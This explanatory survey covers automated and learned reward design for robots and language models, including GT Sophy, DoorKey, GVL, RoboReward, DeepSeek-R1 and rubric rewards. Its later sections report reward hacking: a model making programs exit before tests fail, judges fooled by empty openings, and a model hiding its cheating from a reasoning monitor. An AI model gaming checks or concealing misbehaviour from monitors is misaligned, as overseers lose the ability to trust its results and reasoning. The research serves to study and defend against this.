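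In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a team that includes Sony AI researchers tried to replace manual reward design with written instructions. A language model writes the rewards, and a filter passes only those that best fit earlier judgements on to training. Because the search has no score to rank the trained agents by, it compares them in pairs. A vision-language model describes clips of two agents, and a language model picks the better one. The program combines these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. A person then watches the top-ranked agent and comments on it before the next round.

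The team reports agents competitive with GT Sophy, as well as new kinds of driving. This is a stronger test than most because GT Sophy came from a long expert effort rather than a benchmark's default reward. A person no longer has to set a weight for collisions, but still has to watch the cars and explain what is wrong with their driving.

### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied tasks that an agent is unlikely to solve by chance, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal in a grid called DoorKey. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to write hints for such tasks and found two common faults.

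They call the first flaw "reward flooding". One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. With their discount factor of 0.99, a long run of such steps is worth up to 2, more than a goal reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The bonus for steps to the right in the corridor had the same flaw.

The second fault is misunderstanding the environment. The model confused the numbers that stand for the agent's actions, or used information that the simulator doesn't supply. More rarely, the hints were too small to matter.

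Their remedy is a short trial run after each attempt, followed by a warning to the model if the numbers look suspicious. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, for example, the warning is about reward hacking. These are success rates after training, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | No hints | First attempt | After revision | Human-written hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
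| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revising the generated rewards made them work in the first two tasks. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best without a generated reward, so adding one can also make performance worse.

The warnings helped less than the table suggests, because the language models also had a list of common mistakes when they revised the rewards, but not when they first wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which the models had the same list and a full description of the environment for the first attempt. The faults in using the simulator disappeared. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences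 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With these instructions, Claude Opus 5's first attempts already succeeded 91% of the time in DoorKey and 84% in KeyCorridor.

Automatic warnings can also be wrong. Simulated runners have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 and an average reward of about 2,000, and it warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed terms that had been useful. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the reward wasn't the main problem, since even the standard reward gave a return of only 882 after 1,600 episodes of training. With the corrected warning system, the return was 472 after a final training run of 1,000 episodes.

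Potential-based hints would prevent flooding. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's estimate of progress as the potential, so that a bad estimate could slow learning but not change the best policy. However, the potential also depends on the current subgoal, and the hints as defined in the paper don't cancel when the subgoal changes, so this guarantee seems to hold only while the subgoal stays the same.

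### Where the designer's work went

In simulated robotics, language models now do much of the work of writing reward terms and choosing weights. The designer still has to define the metric, describe the task and check the results.

A metric is usually easier to write than a reward because it only has to rank trained agents, not guide an agent that is still learning. It can be as sparse as "the package arrived". But a search is more likely than a single training run to produce an agent that exploits a gap in the metric, since any of 40 agents may find one. If a designer sees an arm press with 3 kilonewtons, the obvious fix is to add a force limit to the metric and search again, which is the same trial and error once used to tune the reward.

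Writing the task description also takes care. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues had to write them, and BIRD reports finding inaccurate task descriptions. In Wang and colleagues' fairer test, a complete description eliminated one class of errors before any training.

Checking is the hardest part to hand over to a language model. BIRD reports that Claude Opus 5 had been rating clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed only because people looked at the clips, which they then re-recorded from better angles.

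It is still unclear whether this takes less time than writing the reward by hand. Lee and colleagues put a search at 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one, but computing time is a poor measure of the designer's time. Designers probably save a lot of time on tasks like opening a drawer, where anyone can see whether the robot has succeeded. For the robot that scratches a patient's arm, someone still has to know how much force is safe, measure it and include it in the metric.

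## Can one learned judge give rewards for many tasks?

A reward search produces code for one task, so each new task needs a new search. A trained reward model could avoid this. It scores a recording of the agent's behaviour against an instruction in ordinary words, so the designer can change the task by changing the instruction. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their reward models on people's comparisons for a single task, whereas newer models are supposed to work on tasks they weren't trained for.

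### From a video to a number

The obvious method is to show a general-purpose vision-language model a video of a robot and ask how complete the task is in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that this fails. The scores tend to rise steadily whatever the robot does, probably because the model takes the order of the frames as a clue. Their remedy, generative value learning (GVL), is to shuffle the frames:

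1. Take 30 frames from the video. Keep the first one in place and shuffle the rest.
2. Give the model the instruction and ask for a completion percentage for each frame, with its earlier answers in view so that the scores stay consistent.
3. Put the frames and their scores back in order.

The first frame has to stay in place because many videos also make sense backwards. For example, a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played in reverse.

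GVL needs no training on robots. Ma, Hejna and colleagues tested it on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, most of them successful demonstrations. They measured how well the scores rose with time, with 1 meaning that the scores put the frames in the right order. Most of the results were strongly positive. But *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 0.21 on a similar measure for GVL in new scenes. That test used a different language model as well as different videos, so it is hard to tell which lowered the score.

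Other researchers train a judge specifically to give rewards. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data. The judge learns to score frame t of a T-frame video as t/T if the instruction matches the video, and as 0 if the instruction belongs to another video.

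Demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a judge trained on them alone may never learn what failure looks like. ReWiND creates failures by playing part of a video backwards. For example, given a ten-frame video of a robot lifting a cup, it plays frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3, which looks as if the robot has dropped the cup. The target scores for these frames rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3, in steps of 0.1.

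On 17 tasks outside the training set, the judge's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the true order. Without the rewound videos, the correlation was 0.56. However, the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. They took place in the same simulator, and one was to close a door when the judge had already seen a door opening. Without demonstrations from that simulator, the correlation fell to 0.18.

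Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created examples of failure by pairing existing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and no success at "clean the pot on the stove". They created other examples by cutting successful videos short. Their judge uses a fixed rubric to score each whole episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

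They trained judges of two sizes on 45,072 scored episodes and compared them with 20 other models on 2,831 episodes with unfamiliar instructions. The larger judge's scores were off by 0.67 of a level on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. The lead over GPT-5 mini is tiny, but the judge is a small open model that a laboratory can run itself. Its accuracy was uneven, and its average error rose to 1.39 levels on recordings of one two-armed robot.

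The altered examples did most of the work. When the researchers trained the smaller judge without them, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

### A judge has to recognise failure

Liang and colleagues collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. A failed attempt has no obvious progress score, because the robot may almost finish and then drop the object. Ranking a success above a failure is easier, so their judge learns from comparisons between videos as well as from progress scores.

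They then tested three versions on 976 recordings from laboratories whose data no judge had seen:

| Training | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons as well | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The middle column hardly changes, while the agreement in the last column doubles. A judge can therefore score very well on successful videos and still be bad at telling success from failure. The last column matters more because an agent that is still learning mostly fails. The best *RoboReward* judge scored 0.50 there.

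### What robots learned from these judges

In the tests on real robots, all the robots began with a policy that could already do something. The judge's scores then guided further training:

| Judge | Task | Success before | Success after | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Average of five two-armed tasks | 12% | 68% | Another learned judge: 10% |
| RoboReward, larger | Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | Human: 75% |
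| RoboReward, larger | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human: 90% |
| Robometer | One-stage task | 20% | 85% | RoboReward, smaller: 55% |
| Robometer | Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | RoboReward, smaller: 20% |

The improvements over the starting policies are large, but the differences between rewards are less certain because the *RoboReward* and *Robometer* figures come from only 20 trials each. The gap between 10 successes with a judge's rewards and 15 with a human's could easily be due to chance.

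The judges still needed people. In ReWiND, a person told the program when the robot had succeeded, and people put the objects back after each attempt. Robometer detects success itself, but someone still has to reset the scene.

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap between the two judges to RoboReward often giving the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. That score ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

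Giving partial credit made learning faster. In simulated tests by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, a learned progress score worked almost as well as the simulator's own success signal, while a learned success-or-failure score did significantly worse. Liang and colleagues found that their frame-by-frame scores worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three they tried. This is consistent with the corridor example, where the dense reward suited a learner that gave little weight to future rewards.

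A progress score can also mislead an agent if the designer uses it as the reward at every step. Suppose that finishing the task ends the episode and γ is 0.99. A robot that finishes in 20 steps, with progress rising evenly from 0.05 to 1, collects at most 10.5. One that stops at 80% and waits forever collects 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. Potential-based shaping can't solve this when the judge is the only source of reward. With a potential of 0 at the end, it gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn. The designer has to add a reward for success or reward only the final result.

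### Learning from nothing, and learning to fool the judge

An untrained robot is a harder test for a judge, because its random movements don't resemble anything in a collection of demonstrations. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random policies on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a judge's scores as the only reward. The judge compares recent frames, describes what has changed and whether the change helps, and then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

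Robots trained with this judge reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge they did so on seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on five. Robometer and RoboReward, which had improved partly trained robots, led to almost no success outside a few tasks in Meta-World. The *SOLE-R1* team ran these tests of its competitors itself, but it is plausible that Robometer and RoboReward work better with partly trained robots, because a robot that already succeeds one time in five gives a judge familiar scenes to score.

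The team also compared each judge's progress scores with the true outcome. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed through reward hacking. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of sight, and gave credit when a gripper was only close to its target. When SOLE-R1 failed, its scores were more often correctly low, but too flat or noisy to learn from.

Schroeder and colleagues tested which parts of the training protected against hacking by removing them one at a time:

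- Without imperfect attempts in the training data, robots hacked the judge much more often, because scenes that merely looked close to the goal got high scores.
- Without general training in spatial reasoning and in comparing images, hacking also increased.
- Without the written reasoning, learning got worse, but mainly because the scores became flat. The robots did not fool the judge more often.

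The best-supported countermeasure is to show the judge more kinds of failure. But this doesn't make its rewards safe to maximise, and the team warns that robots can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar situations.

### The price of asking at every step

Hand-written rewards cost almost nothing to compute, but a large model has to process images, and a simulated robot may need a million steps of training. *RoboJev* (2026) gives a recent measurement for an open judge of robot success. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a median of 0.257 seconds per answer on one H100, a graphics card for data centres, at an assumed rent of $2.69 an hour. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, give figures for two other methods. One has a model describe each image in words, and the other only compares numerical codes for the image and the goal. At these speeds, one million steps would take:

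| Method | When it gives a score | Judging time |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each image, about 2 s | Every step | 23 days |
| RoboJev, 0.257 s | Every step | 71 hours |
| RoboJev, 0.257 s | End of each 200-step episode | 21 minutes |
| Reward-Zero, about 5 ms | Every step | 1.4 hours |

RoboJev would cost about $192 if it scored every step and about $1 if it scored only the end of each episode. These estimates are for producing one answer at a time and exclude the time for preparing the video. Processing many images together would help, but fast simulators make the problem worse by running thousands of robots at once. This is one reason Lee and colleagues designed RDA to write reward code instead of scoring every step.

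Judges that need less computation are worse at detecting progress. In Reward-Zero's small test, the score rose between successive stages of a task only 72% of the time, although image descriptions did no better, at 67%. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues used the score to supplement a hand-written dense reward. Another way to reduce computation is to use a good judge less often. SOLE-R1 can score some frames and interpolate the scores for the rest.

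A designer who uses a learned judge therefore has to choose between a dense reward that takes a lot of computation and a sparse one that takes little.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers of language models face a similar choice. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, and the program rewards answers that the model should write more often. If the result can be checked, the program needs no judge. It can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests, and rewards based on such checks are called verifiable rewards.

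DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) showed that a model can learn a lot from such a simple reward. The researchers trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, though the researchers had not written rewards for either.

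The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the same problem as in the corridor, and a language model avoids it only because earlier training has taught it enough to succeed sometimes.

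The DeepSeek researchers avoided neural reward models for this stage because they found that large-scale training with them may lead to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They did use reward models later, for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule could determine the answer. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, they say they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

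A verifiable reward can have loopholes too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned to pass programming tests by making the program exit before the tests could fail. The test result was objective, but it didn't measure whether the code worked.

The larger limitation is coverage. A program can check a sum, but not whether medical advice is clear and complete.

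### Turning a rubric into a number

A rubric divides a vague judgement into smaller ones. For each question, somebody writes a list of criteria, and a language model decides which of them an answer meets. If cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed, and two answers get these marks:

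| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to pinch the soft part of the nose | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't tell the user to tilt the head back | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains when to get medical help | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions a common cause | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Answer B gets the higher reward despite the bad advice, because its two extra points add up to 1.0 and it loses only 0.9. Raising the weight of the second criterion above 1.0 would put Answer A ahead. Tuning a walking robot's tilt penalty involves the same problem.

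*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics using reference answers. The researchers compared the weighted sum with a single overall score from a judge that read the whole rubric, and the overall score worked better. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it gave a relative improvement of up to about 30% over training with a judge that had no rubric. Rubrics also helped smaller judges agree with people's preferences.

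This is good evidence that a rubric can improve a judge outside mathematics, but weaker evidence that the answers were better for patients, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and a language-model judge. An overall score is also less transparent than the weighted sum, since nobody can recalculate it by hand.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes its own criteria for each question, then critiques and scores the answers. It can do this several times and add up the scores. With 32 attempts, the 27-billion-parameter judge performed about as well on tests of reward models as a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once.

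Averaging a judge's repeated scores for the same answer reduces random error, by a factor of about 5.7 for 32 scores if the errors are independent. But if the judge consistently scores long answers too high, the average will also be too high, and an agent in training can learn to write long answers. Tests on a fixed set of answers don't measure this effect, because those answers weren't written by an agent that had learned to exploit the judge.

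### Rewarding the answer or each step

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the solution, which makes it denser. If a model makes its first mistake in step 7 of a ten-step proof, an outcome reward of 0 does not show that the first six steps were right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared a judge trained on the steps of solutions to mathematics problems with one trained on final answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps to train the first judge. The researchers then used each judge to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The judge of steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the judge of final answers. The test did not use the judges for reinforcement learning, so no model had a chance to learn their weaknesses.

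How a program combines the step scores also matters. If each correct step earns 1, a model can earn more by adding trivial steps, which is another form of the flooding problem. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimated probabilities that the steps were correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each then score 0.60, and 20 such steps score 0.36. This penalizes padding, but it also penalizes a careful proof that needs more steps.

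The DeepSeek researchers also tried process rewards but decided against them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check automatically, and a learned judge of steps can lead to reward hacking. Their decision doesn't show that process rewards can't work, but when a model already solves some of the problems, a sparse, correct reward can be more useful than a dense one that contains errors.

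### Judges of text under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller ones on its preferences to act as judges. When a language model was trained against a smaller judge, both scores rose at first, but later the "true" score fell while the judge's score kept rising. Larger judges and more training data delayed the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original language model did not improve the true score for the same amount of movement, so in this setting it worked much like stopping training early.

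A judge can also be fooled by an answer that contains no solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a known solution. Some accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or a phrase like "Thought process:". In one training run, the language model learned to write little more than such openings, and the judge kept rewarding it. When the researchers added 20,000 openings without solutions, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, its false acceptance rate fell almost to zero. As with SOLE-R1, training on examples of failure made the judge harder to fool, at least in the ways its trainers had already seen.

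Using a second judge as part of the reward can backfire. Baker and colleagues had a language model read the trained model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and penalised what it found. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it, so its reasoning was no longer useful for catching reward hacking.

### Is this hand-tuning again?

Writing a prompt or a rubric can involve the same trial and error as setting weights. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) rewarded a simulated car by comparing the scene with a phrase. They argue that "drive safely" is too vague, because safe driving can look like almost anything, so they rewarded the car when the scene was unlike "a collision is happening". For images, they changed the phrase to "White car collides with a blue car" and replaced the simulator's plain rectangles with realistic cars. Reward-Zero also needs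 careful wording, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open" instead of a command to open it, and its bonus has three numerical settings.

When the same prompt works for many tasks, a designer with a new task may only have to write a sentence. Schroeder and colleagues used fixed prompting across their 40 tasks, and RoboReward uses one five-level rubric for every task. Most of the work in these systems went into collecting and labelling examples. If the judge is accurate enough, reusing it saves far more effort than a search that has to start again for each task.

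When a learned judge gives the wrong rewards, the designer may be worse off than with hand-written code. An engineer whose judge rewards picking up the wrong object can't fix it by adjusting a weight in the code, and may have to collect new examples and retrain the judge. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of large reward models in general. Fine-tuning can help. On a new set of robot failures, it raised Robometer's ranking agreement from 0.44 to 0.80, but that took about 11,000 recordings, which is a lot to collect to fix one faulty reward.

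Rubrics for language models fall between the two. A person can read the nosebleed rubric, see why Answer B won and correct the weight. But when thousands of questions each have their own rubric, nobody can check them all this way. A language model that writes the rubrics will also repeat some of its mistakes.
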